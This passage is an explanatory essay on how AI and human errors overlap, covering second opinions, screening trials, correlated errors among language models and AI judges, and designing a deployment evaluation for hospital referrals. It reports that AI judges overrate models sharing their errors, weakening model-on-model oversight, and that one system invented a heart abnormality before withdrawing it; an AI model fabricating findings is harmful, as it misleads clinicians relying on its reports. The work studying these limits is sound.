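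According to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a professional ethics opinion lets lawyers verify less when earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on a tool. But lawyers usually have no evidence of where a particular tool fails on a particular task, so they must either check everything, and lose much of the time they hoped to save, or accept a significant risk.

Spot checks can remove more errors when the errors cluster. Suppose 1,000 cases, in 20 batches of 50, contain 20 errors, and a supervisor checks 50 cases at random. She has about a 64% chance of finding at least one error. If a tired employee made all 20 in one batch, she can recheck that batch after finding one, so on average she will remove about 13. If a model's errors are scattered at random, she will remove only one on average. If the model's errors cluster by type, such as misread charts, she can recheck similar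 cases, provided someone recognises the type.

Many supervisors also stop checking a junior's routine work before they stop checking the hard cases. In the earlier example, where a specialist and a model had the same score on a hard exam, a supervisor who reviewed only the hard cases and caught every error in them would miss about one of the specialist's errors and 27 of the model's. Also checking a random 100 of the 900 routine cases would catch about three of the model's errors, enough to alert the supervisor to the problem, but would leave the other 24 uncaught.

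## When different errors make a useful second opinion

Unfamiliar errors are harder for a supervisor to catch, but they can help when a model and an expert judge the same case separately. If the two rarely fail on the same cases, most errors by either produce a disagreement, and someone can recheck the case.

Suppose an expert and a model are each wrong on 10% of yes-or-no cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of cases. If the errors overlap with a kappa of 0.5, both are wrong on 5.5%. (Chance agreement is 82%, so a kappa of 0.5 means that they agree on 91% of cases. Each is wrong alone on half of the other 9%, which leaves 5.5% on which both are wrong.)

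The drawback of different errors is that disagreements rise from 9% of cases to 18%. The last three columns of the table show how many cases are still wrong after someone resolves the disagreements, depending on how often that person picks the right answer.

| Errors | Both wrong | Disagreements | Still wrong if 50% resolved correctly | If 80% | If 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical (kappa 1) | 10% | 0% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
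| Overlapping (kappa 0.5) | 5.5% | 9% | 10% | 7.3% | 5.5% |
| Independent (kappa 0) | 1% | 18% | 10% | 4.6% | 1% |

A second opinion doesn't help someone who resolves disagreements by guessing, however different the model's errors are from the expert's. Errors are easier to detect on questions with many possible answers, because the expert and the model may disagree even when both are wrong.

A second opinion is harder to use when it comes from the less accurate party. If the model is wrong on 5% of cases, the expert is wrong on 10%, and their errors are independent, the two disagree on 14% of cases, and the model is right in 68% of those. Anyone who resolves fewer than 68% of disagreements correctly would do better to always accept the model's answer. If the model's error rate falls to 1%, that threshold rises to 92%.

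### How much people and models could add to each other

Physicians and language models seem to miss different diagnoses. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) gave five language models, including GPT-4, 2,133 written cases for which physicians had submitted 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses. They then merged the lists by weighted voting. Mixed groups did better than physicians or models alone. When a model's list of five left out the correct diagnosis, an individual physician's list included it 30% to 38% of the time, depending on the model.

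Voting worked because the wrong answers were spread across different diagnoses. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they ranked the same wrong diagnosis first less often than two models did, so wrong diagnoses received fewer votes than correct ones. But the researchers merged the lists afterwards, so no physician could be misled by a model's answer. The cases came from a teaching platform that probably left out many routine ones, and Zöller and colleagues regard their gains as an upper limit on what a clinic could expect.

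*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compared the majority verdict of 48 experts on 89 management research pitches with the verdict of two small, specially trained models. The experts and the models were both right on 24 pitches, only the models were right on 32, only the experts on 13, and neither on 20. These counts give a kappa of about 0.03, so the errors were almost independent.

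Someone who always knew which verdict to trust would have been right on 69 pitches, or 78%, compared with 63% for the models alone. But the models were right in 32 of the 45 disagreements, so an editor choosing between the verdicts would have to pick the right one more than 71% of the time to improve on the models.

### Why teams often fall short

In experiments, combining people with AI has often failed to produce this potential gain. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. According to MIT Sloan, the combinations did significantly worse on average than the better of the human or the AI alone. They were more likely to succeed at creating content and at tasks where people outperformed the AI. A person who outperforms the AI is presumably also better at deciding when to take its advice.

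Those experiments used older AI systems, but some later results are similar. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial in which physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with access seem to have made little use of a very good second opinion, whereas the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions on mammograms relied on the AI too much.

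Automatic rules for choosing between a person's answer and a model's have not done much better. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) combined answers from GPT-5-mini and people recruited online, using each side's stated confidence. The combination scored 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so perfect choices would have scored 77.8%. The rules found few of those questions because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

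*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026), a larger study, used tasks on which people and models were more evenly matched, such as recognising deceptive or unsafe behaviour by AI systems. It collected judgments on 3,957 items from 416 people recruited online. The majority answer of three people was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet was right 65.3%. Always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. But the rules the study tested for combining the two averaged 0.3 points below the better single source, even with the best rule for each setup chosen in hindsight.

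Shi and colleagues also tried giving people the AI's help before they answered. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% after seeing three candidate answers from the model. On questions that Sonnet got right, their accuracy rose by 7.3 points. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the human answers were much less useful for correcting the model. The researchers caution that these comparisons do not establish cause and effect, and the participants were not specialists. Still, an organisation that wants a second opinion has good reason to collect it before the second judge sees the first answer.

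Specialists have benefited from a model in at least one randomised trial. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which nine general cardiologists assessed the records of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two cardiologists assessed each patient, one of them with help from AMIE, an experimental Google system. Heart specialists who did not know which assessments were assisted found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted assessments and 24.3% of the unassisted ones.

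AMIE made errors too. In one case it invented an abnormality of the heart muscle, then withdrew the claim when the cardiologist questioned it. A second opinion should work this way, but the randomised comparison did not include AMIE working alone, so it can't show whether the cardiologists improved on the model or just adopted its better answers.

Better assessments on paper may also make little difference to patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial with 9,691 patients in 16 Kenyan clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had a language model's help and 2.0% of the others. Failures were rare in both groups, which limited how many a second opinion could prevent. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with help, but the interval ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial is therefore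 consistent with a modest benefit but does not establish one.

### Breast screening: measuring the combined result

The evidence is stronger for breast-cancer screening, because a large trial tested radiologists and an AI system together in ordinary practice. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to AI-supported reading.

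The AI system was a neural network built for mammograms, not a language model. It gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read examinations with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The system also marked suspicious areas for them.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) added the interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

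| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI support, radiologists found 29% more cancers per woman screened and did 44% fewer readings. The trial was designed to show that AI support would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%, and it narrowly did so. The rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Because that interval includes 1, the trial does not show that the rate fell.

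The AI-supported group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. The next screening round might have found many of the additional cancers anyway, and some might never have caused harm. Sensitivity is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that screening found, so finding harmless cancers raises it without helping anyone. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis.

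MASAI's advantage is that it measured the whole effect of using the AI, including any cancers that radiologists overlooked because the AI had given a low score, but it did not test whether the AI and the radiologists missed different cancers. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* notes that the trial covered one country, one AI system and radiologists with moderate to high experience, so a clinic with less experienced staff could get different results.

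Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to a true second opinion. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists could not see the AI's results, and examinations with a high AI score went to a consensus conference even if no radiologist had selected them. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that one radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) reports that the AI alone found 2% fewer cancers than two radiologists, though the intervals for the two comparisons overlap.

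Screening probably suits second opinions because disagreements are fairly easy to resolve. An AI system can mark a spot on an image, and a radiologist can look at it again. The same is true of colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a colonoscopy trial in which AI marking raised the share of patients with a detected precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. When a physician's conclusion about a long, complicated case differs from a model's, there is no single spot to check.

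### Why a second model is a weaker check

A second model costs far less than a second radiologist, so companies often have models check each other. These checks catch fewer errors than you would expect from the models' accuracy, because the models tend to make the same ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

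Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models using a new measure of similarity, CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement). CAPA adapts error consistency by counting different wrong answers as disagreement and by using the probability each model gives to every option, which captures how close the model came to choosing another answer. The observed agreement between two models is the probability that they would pick the same option if each sampled an answer from its own probabilities, averaged over all questions.

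If *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right answer, and each question has *k* options, then

expected = *q*₁*q*₂ + (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂)/(*k* − 1)

CAPA = (observed − expected)/(1 − expected)

The two test-takers in the earlier example each scored 80% on 200 questions. Both were right on 144 and both wrong on 24, and they chose the same wrong letter on 16 of those 24. If they were fully confident in every answer, their observed agreement would be 160/200 = 0.80 and their expected agreement 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653, which gives a CAPA of 0.42. Their error consistency is higher, at 0.50, because CAPA counts the eight questions where they chose different wrong letters as disagreements and error consistency does not.

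Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

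An AI judge that shares a model's misconception will mark the resulting wrong answer as correct. If a model is wrong on 20% of questions and the judge shares half of those errors but makes no others, the model will appear to score 90% instead of 80%. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate weaker models and underrate stronger ones, since a judge can't credit a correct answer to a question it gets wrong itself. Expert-level claims that rely on an AI judge should therefore be checked against human grading.

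The same problem appears with much newer models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. At 92% accuracy, two independent judges would both be wrong on 0.64% of cases. Multiplying by 7.7 gives about 5%, compared with each model's total error rate of 8%, so a second model would repeat roughly 60% of the first one's errors and could reveal at most about 40%.

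Using more models helps little when their errors are correlated. The three judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so together they provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges, by the formula used earlier for altered versions of the same medical case, 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56). *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models from seven families were worth about two independent judges on language-reasoning questions. On one of the test sets, the nine models were wrong 9% of the time even when they all agreed. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

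Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the official answers. Kohli's answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people, and a model could reasonably disagree with it on ambiguous questions. This is less of a problem in forecasting, because events determine the correct answers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

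A less similar checker does not always help, because it may also be less accurate. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models shared few errors with small open models, which were much less accurate. On one test, a mixed panel of 11 scored 91.5%, while the three leading models scored 93.3%. On another, the mixed panel scored higher, 71.3% to 68.0%. People may be less likely than another model to share a model's errors. In Shi and colleagues' study, the correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between two models.

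### When everyone uses the same model

Shared errors also change how harm is distributed. Suppose 100 hospitals each treat one patient with a rare combination of conditions. If each hospital's doctor has an independent 5% chance of misjudging it, about five patients will get the wrong treatment. If every hospital relies on one model that has a 5% chance of always misjudging this combination, there is a 95% chance that no patient gets the wrong treatment and a 5% chance that all 100 do. The average number of patients treated wrongly is the same, but if the model is wrong, a patient who seeks a second opinion at another hospital will get the same mistake. However, the developer can correct the model for every hospital at once, whereas doctors have to learn separately.

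Kim and colleagues simulated a related problem in hiring. Twenty firms ranked the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. This shows how similar the models' judgments were. It doesn't measure unfairness, because 20 perfect recruiters would all have rejected the same 75% of applicants. The harm falls on applicants whom the models wrongly reject, since applying to more firms won't help them much.

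### Should developers aim for human-like errors?

Developers should first try to make errors rarer and less harmful. Training a model to repeat human mistakes would mean giving up correct answers. If two versions of a model make the same number of errors and those errors are equally harmful, the better choice depends on who else will judge the same cases.

Human-like errors are better when a model takes over an expert's work within an existing system of checks, because colleagues know where to look for them. When a model gives an expert a second opinion, it is better for the model to err on different cases than the expert does, provided someone can resolve the disagreements. When one model monitors another, it matters most that their errors differ from each other. If nobody else judges the case, it matters very little whether the model's errors resemble human ones.

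Different errors can also help in training. Goel and colleagues found that a stronger model trained on a weaker model's answers improved more when the two had made less similar errors before training.

Developers do not yet have a reliable way to produce the errors they want. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that people's and models' forecasting errors tend to go in the same direction. Prompting models to correct for human errors, argue against people's reasoning or use different information did not work reliably. The paper concludes that models would need new training methods for this purpose. Goel and colleagues also call it an open problem to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable.

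It may be easier to make a model's errors recognisable than to control which cases it gets wrong. A model that misses different cases from an expert can still show the expert what to check, such as the suspicious area on a mammogram or the passage in a contract that supports its answer. The expert can then reject bad suggestions quickly and benefit from the cases that only the model got right.

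## Designing an evaluation that supports a decision to deploy

An employer can rarely tell from published benchmarks whether a model can do a particular job, because they test other tasks and seldom compare the model's errors with those of the employer's staff. The employer can run its own evaluation instead.

The example in this section, including its figures, is invented. A hospital receives 20,000 referral letters a year from family doctors. Hospital doctors read each letter and decide which clinic should see the patient and how soon. The hospital wants to know whether a model could do this work.

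### Naming the use and the worst errors

The hospital first has to decide exactly what the model would do and which errors would be worst. Here the model would sort letters without a doctor reading them, and the worst error would be to put a patient with signs of cancer in the routine queue. Choosing the wrong clinic or marking a letter as too urgent wastes time but usually does less harm. Before anyone sees a result, the hospital should also set the highest rate of severe errors it would accept. Otherwise it may be tempted to pick a limit the model meets.

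Suppose the hospital sets the limit for severe errors at 0.5% of letters. By the rule of three, the model would have to sort about 600 letters without a severe error to show that it meets this limit. At five minutes a letter, 500 letters would take each participating doctor about 42 hours, and the hospital can't spare them for longer. The hospital therefore knows before it starts that its test can reveal serious problems but can't show that the model is safe enough to work alone.

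A common mistake at this stage is to test a general ability, such as "medical reasoning", and assume that the result applies to the job. The test may then have low construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about what the test is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmarks defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The hospital's task is easier to define, because success means that each patient reaches the right clinic in time.

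### Choosing the cases

The hospital draws its 500 letters at random from the past year, so that routine letters are as common in the test as they are at work. Many evaluators instead use readily available material, such as teaching cases or letters that staff remember because they were difficult. Bean and colleagues found that 12% of benchmarks relied entirely on such material and another 27% relied on it partly. One of their examples is a mathematics exam that bans calculators and therefore uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score on it doesn't predict how well a model will handle larger numbers.

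If a tenth of letters are urgent, however, the 500 will include only about 50 on which the model could make the worst error. The hospital could add a second sample of only urgent letters, which it can find by looking up patients who turned out to be seriously ill. It should report the results for this sample separately.

### Getting comparable answers

Two of the hospital's doctors and the model then sort the same 500 letters. The hospital can also measure how much the two doctors' errors overlap. The doctors work as they normally would, and the hospital records their experience, time limits and tools.

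Comparing the model with the decisions already in the hospital's records would be cheaper but could be misleading, because the doctors who made those decisions may have known the patient or telephoned the family doctor. A separate panel supplies the official answers, since the two doctors in the test would otherwise each be marked partly against their own opinion. The panel can look at what later happened to the patient, but it counts a letter as urgent only if the letter itself contained a warning sign.

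The hospital also fixes the model's version, instructions and settings, and has it sort every letter five times. The hospital decides in advance to compare the first run with the doctors, because staff would act on a single answer. The other runs show which errors recur. If 20 of the 30 errors in the first run recur in every run, taking the most common of the five answers can correct at most the other ten.

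The usual mistake with repeated runs is to count the 2,500 answers as 2,500 cases. If results on the same letter have a correlation of 0.7, the answers provide about as much information as 660 independent letters.

### Classifying the errors

The graders should not know whether an answer came from a doctor or the model. People can often recognise a model's writing, so an assistant first puts all the answers into the same format and mixes them. Two graders then separately record the type and severity of each error, and a third settles disagreements. If the graders suspect that some official answers are wrong, they should check the letters the doctors got wrong as carefully as those the model got wrong, because rechecking only the model's errors could raise its score but not the doctors'.

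A few dozen errors per participant are easy to classify by hand. For larger tests, *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) offers an automated method. A language model reads each wrong answer together with the question and, where available, the official answer and correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct solution requires, identifies the first major error and gives it a short label. Further steps group the labels into categories and assign each error to one.

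Ashury-Tahan and colleagues applied this method to about 7,000 errors by 83 models on 35 datasets and arrived at 17 categories. Faulty logic was the most common, followed by omitting something the task required, which researchers have studied much less. On three difficult benchmarks, including GPQA, about 44% of the errors had little to do with reasoning. Many were miscalculations, miscounts or missing parts of the answer. A developer who assumed that every error on a reasoning benchmark was a reasoning error would try to fix the wrong problem for many of them.

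These categories could help the hospital draw up its own list, but they don't include severity, and they describe only models' errors. The method also labels only the first major error in an answer, so it can miss a more dangerous one later.

The main check on the labels is also weak. Another language model chose the assigned category over a random alternative 92% of the time. But a perfect judge would do so about 94% of the time even if every error had been assigned to its second-best category, because only one of the 16 alternatives would be better. The hospital could apply the same method to the doctors' written answers and compare the results with the model's, but a person should check the labels and rate the severity of the errors.

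### Reading the results

The graders find 30 errors by the model and 40 by each doctor. The table compares the model with the first doctor.

| Errors on 500 letters (invented) | Model | First doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong clinic | 11 | 17 |
| Marked as too urgent | 14 | 21 |
| Urgent letter marked as routine (severe) | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 30 | 40 |

The model's accuracy is 94% and the first doctor's is 92%, but this gap could easily be due to chance. Both got four letters wrong, the model alone got 26 wrong, and the doctor alone got 36 wrong. If they were equally accurate, a split at least as uneven as 26 to 36 would occur about one time in four. The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy ranges from the model being about one percentage point worse to about five percentage points better.

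The difference in overlap is much clearer.

| Pair | Errors on the same letters | Expected by chance | Kappa (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and first doctor | 4 | 2.4 | 0.05 (−0.05 to 0.16) |
| First and second doctor | 20 | 3.2 | 0.46 (0.31 to 0.60) |

Kappa is imprecise when accuracies are this high, but the two intervals are far apart. The hospital can conclude that the first doctor's errors overlap much less with the model's than with the second doctor's. It should also check the model's overlap with the second doctor, in case the first doctor is unusual.

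The severe errors are too few to show whether the model or the first doctor is safer. If both were equally likely to make them, and all seven errors were on different letters, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 2 would occur 45% of the time. If the true rates are 1% for the model and 0.4% for the doctor, the hospital would need about 3,000 random letters to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. About 280 urgent letters would give the same chance, which is a strong reason to collect the second sample.

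The lack of a clear difference doesn't show that the model is equally safe, because the test is consistent with the model making anywhere from roughly 90 fewer severe errors a year than the first doctor to 330 more. In the test, the model made 25 minor and five severe errors, and the doctor made 38 minor and two severe ones. The model therefore did more harm if a severe error is more than about 4.3 times as bad as a minor one, and a delayed cancer diagnosis is surely much worse than that.

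### Wording the claim

The hospital could summarise its results like this:

> On 500 randomly chosen referral letters from this hospital, the model made 30 errors and two of our doctors made 40 each. The difference could be due to chance. The model made five severe errors and one of the doctors made two, but these are too few to show who is safer. The model and that doctor made most of their errors on different letters.

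The summary should also name the model's version and settings. It would not support a claim that the model "sorts referrals as well as a specialist", which would suggest that the model is equally safe. It also does not cover other hospitals, whose letters may look different.

Published benchmarks often leave out the information needed for such a careful statement. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 32% compared models with people. The review's checklists would help the hospital define its task, choose its cases, report uncertainty and look for common failures. But they are meant for benchmark developers, and no item covers how severe a model's errors are or whether experts make the same ones.

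The results are enough to decide that the hospital should not let the model sort letters alone. The model's measured rate of severe errors is 1%, twice the hospital's limit, with an interval from about 0.3% to 2.3%. The true rate could still be below the 0.5% limit, but the hospital has no good reason to assume so.

Because the model and the first doctor are rarely wrong on the same letter, the model could instead be used as a second reader. If both read every letter, exactly one of them is wrong on 62 of the 500, and both are wrong on four. If a colleague resolves 80% of the disagreements correctly, about 12 of those errors will remain, for a total of about 16. With the two doctors as readers, the same calculation leaves 28 errors, because they were both wrong on 20 letters. Adding the model would therefore prevent more errors than adding the second doctor, but the colleague would have 22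 more disagreements to resolve.

### From the test to supervised use

A supervised trial can show how doctors respond to the model's answers and how well the model handles new kinds of letter, which a test on old letters can't. The hospital should decide before the trial what evidence would justify less supervision. Otherwise it could easily reduce supervision just because the planned number of weeks has passed without a complaint.

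Utah's acne-prescribing pilot, which began in October 2026, is an example of deployment in stages. Nolla Health lets an AI system issue first prescriptions to adults without an office visit. Under the company's plan, described in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), two physicians independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the system prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or an escalation.

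ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives a slightly different schedule, with daily reviews in the second stage and weekly reviews of a sample in the third. Before each new stage, the company must get written approval from the state and meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events.

If physicians found no serious failures, the rule of three would show which failure rates these numbers could rule out. The table also includes an earlier Utah pilot in which an AI system renews existing prescriptions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians must check the first 250 renewals in each drug class.

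| Point in the pilot | Cases without a serious failure | Highest rate still plausible | Failures per 10,000 patients at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acne, end of first stage | 100 | 3% | 300 |
| Renewals, one class of drug | 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| Acne, end of second stage | 500 | 0.6% | 60 |

(If the 500 acne patients don't include the first 100, the total is 600 and the last limit is 0.5%.)

These limits apply only if physicians count the right failures. In the first stage, a physician can stop a dangerous prescription before it reaches the patient, so the absence of serious adverse events is little evidence that the system is safe. Physicians need to count the prescriptions they rejected because of a risk of serious harm. Otherwise, a dangerous prescription might appear in the results only as one disagreement between the physician and the system.

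The agreement target has the same weakness as accuracy, because a system can reach 95 agreements out of 100 however severe the other five disagreements are. The target does screen out systems that physicians often disagree with fairly well. A system that physicians would overrule 10% of the time has only about a 6% chance of reaching 95 agreements out of 100, while one they would overrule 4% of the time has a 79% chance. But automation bias could inflate the agreement rate. The company could check for this by asking physicians to choose a treatment for some patients before seeing the system's choice.

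Five hundred patients may also include very few for whom a serious error is possible. For example, some topical acne drugs are unsuitable during pregnancy. If 2% of the 500 were pregnant, there would be about ten such patients, and correct prescriptions for all ten would rule out only failure rates above about 26% in that group. The company could test many more such cases with invented patients before treating real ones.

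The third stage is better at confirming that a common problem is absent than at finding a rare one. With a 10% sample, the system will have issued ten unsafe prescriptions, on average, by the time the sample includes one. To rule out a failure rate above 0.1%, physicians would have to review about 3,000 sampled prescriptions without finding a failure, by which time the system would have issued 30,000. Reviewing every reported side effect will catch some problems sooner, but it will miss a patient whose skin condition was never acne and who reports nothing.

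These small samples are easier to defend because the system can prescribe only preapproved topical treatments and doesn't treat severe acne. Its worst errors are therefore likely to do much less harm than those of a system that could prescribe any drug. The company also has a financial reason to prevent errors, because the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids it from excluding liability for medical harm in its terms of service. The agreement also lets the company share anonymised data with state-vetted auditors, who could count the rejected prescriptions themselves.

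The hospital can't limit the harm in this way, because any letter might concern a patient with cancer. But it can collect evidence while the model works as a second reader. If a doctor records a decision on each letter before seeing the model's answer, two months of ordinary work will provide about 3,300 comparisons. That would give the hospital a good chance of detecting a difference in severe errors as large as the one in the test.
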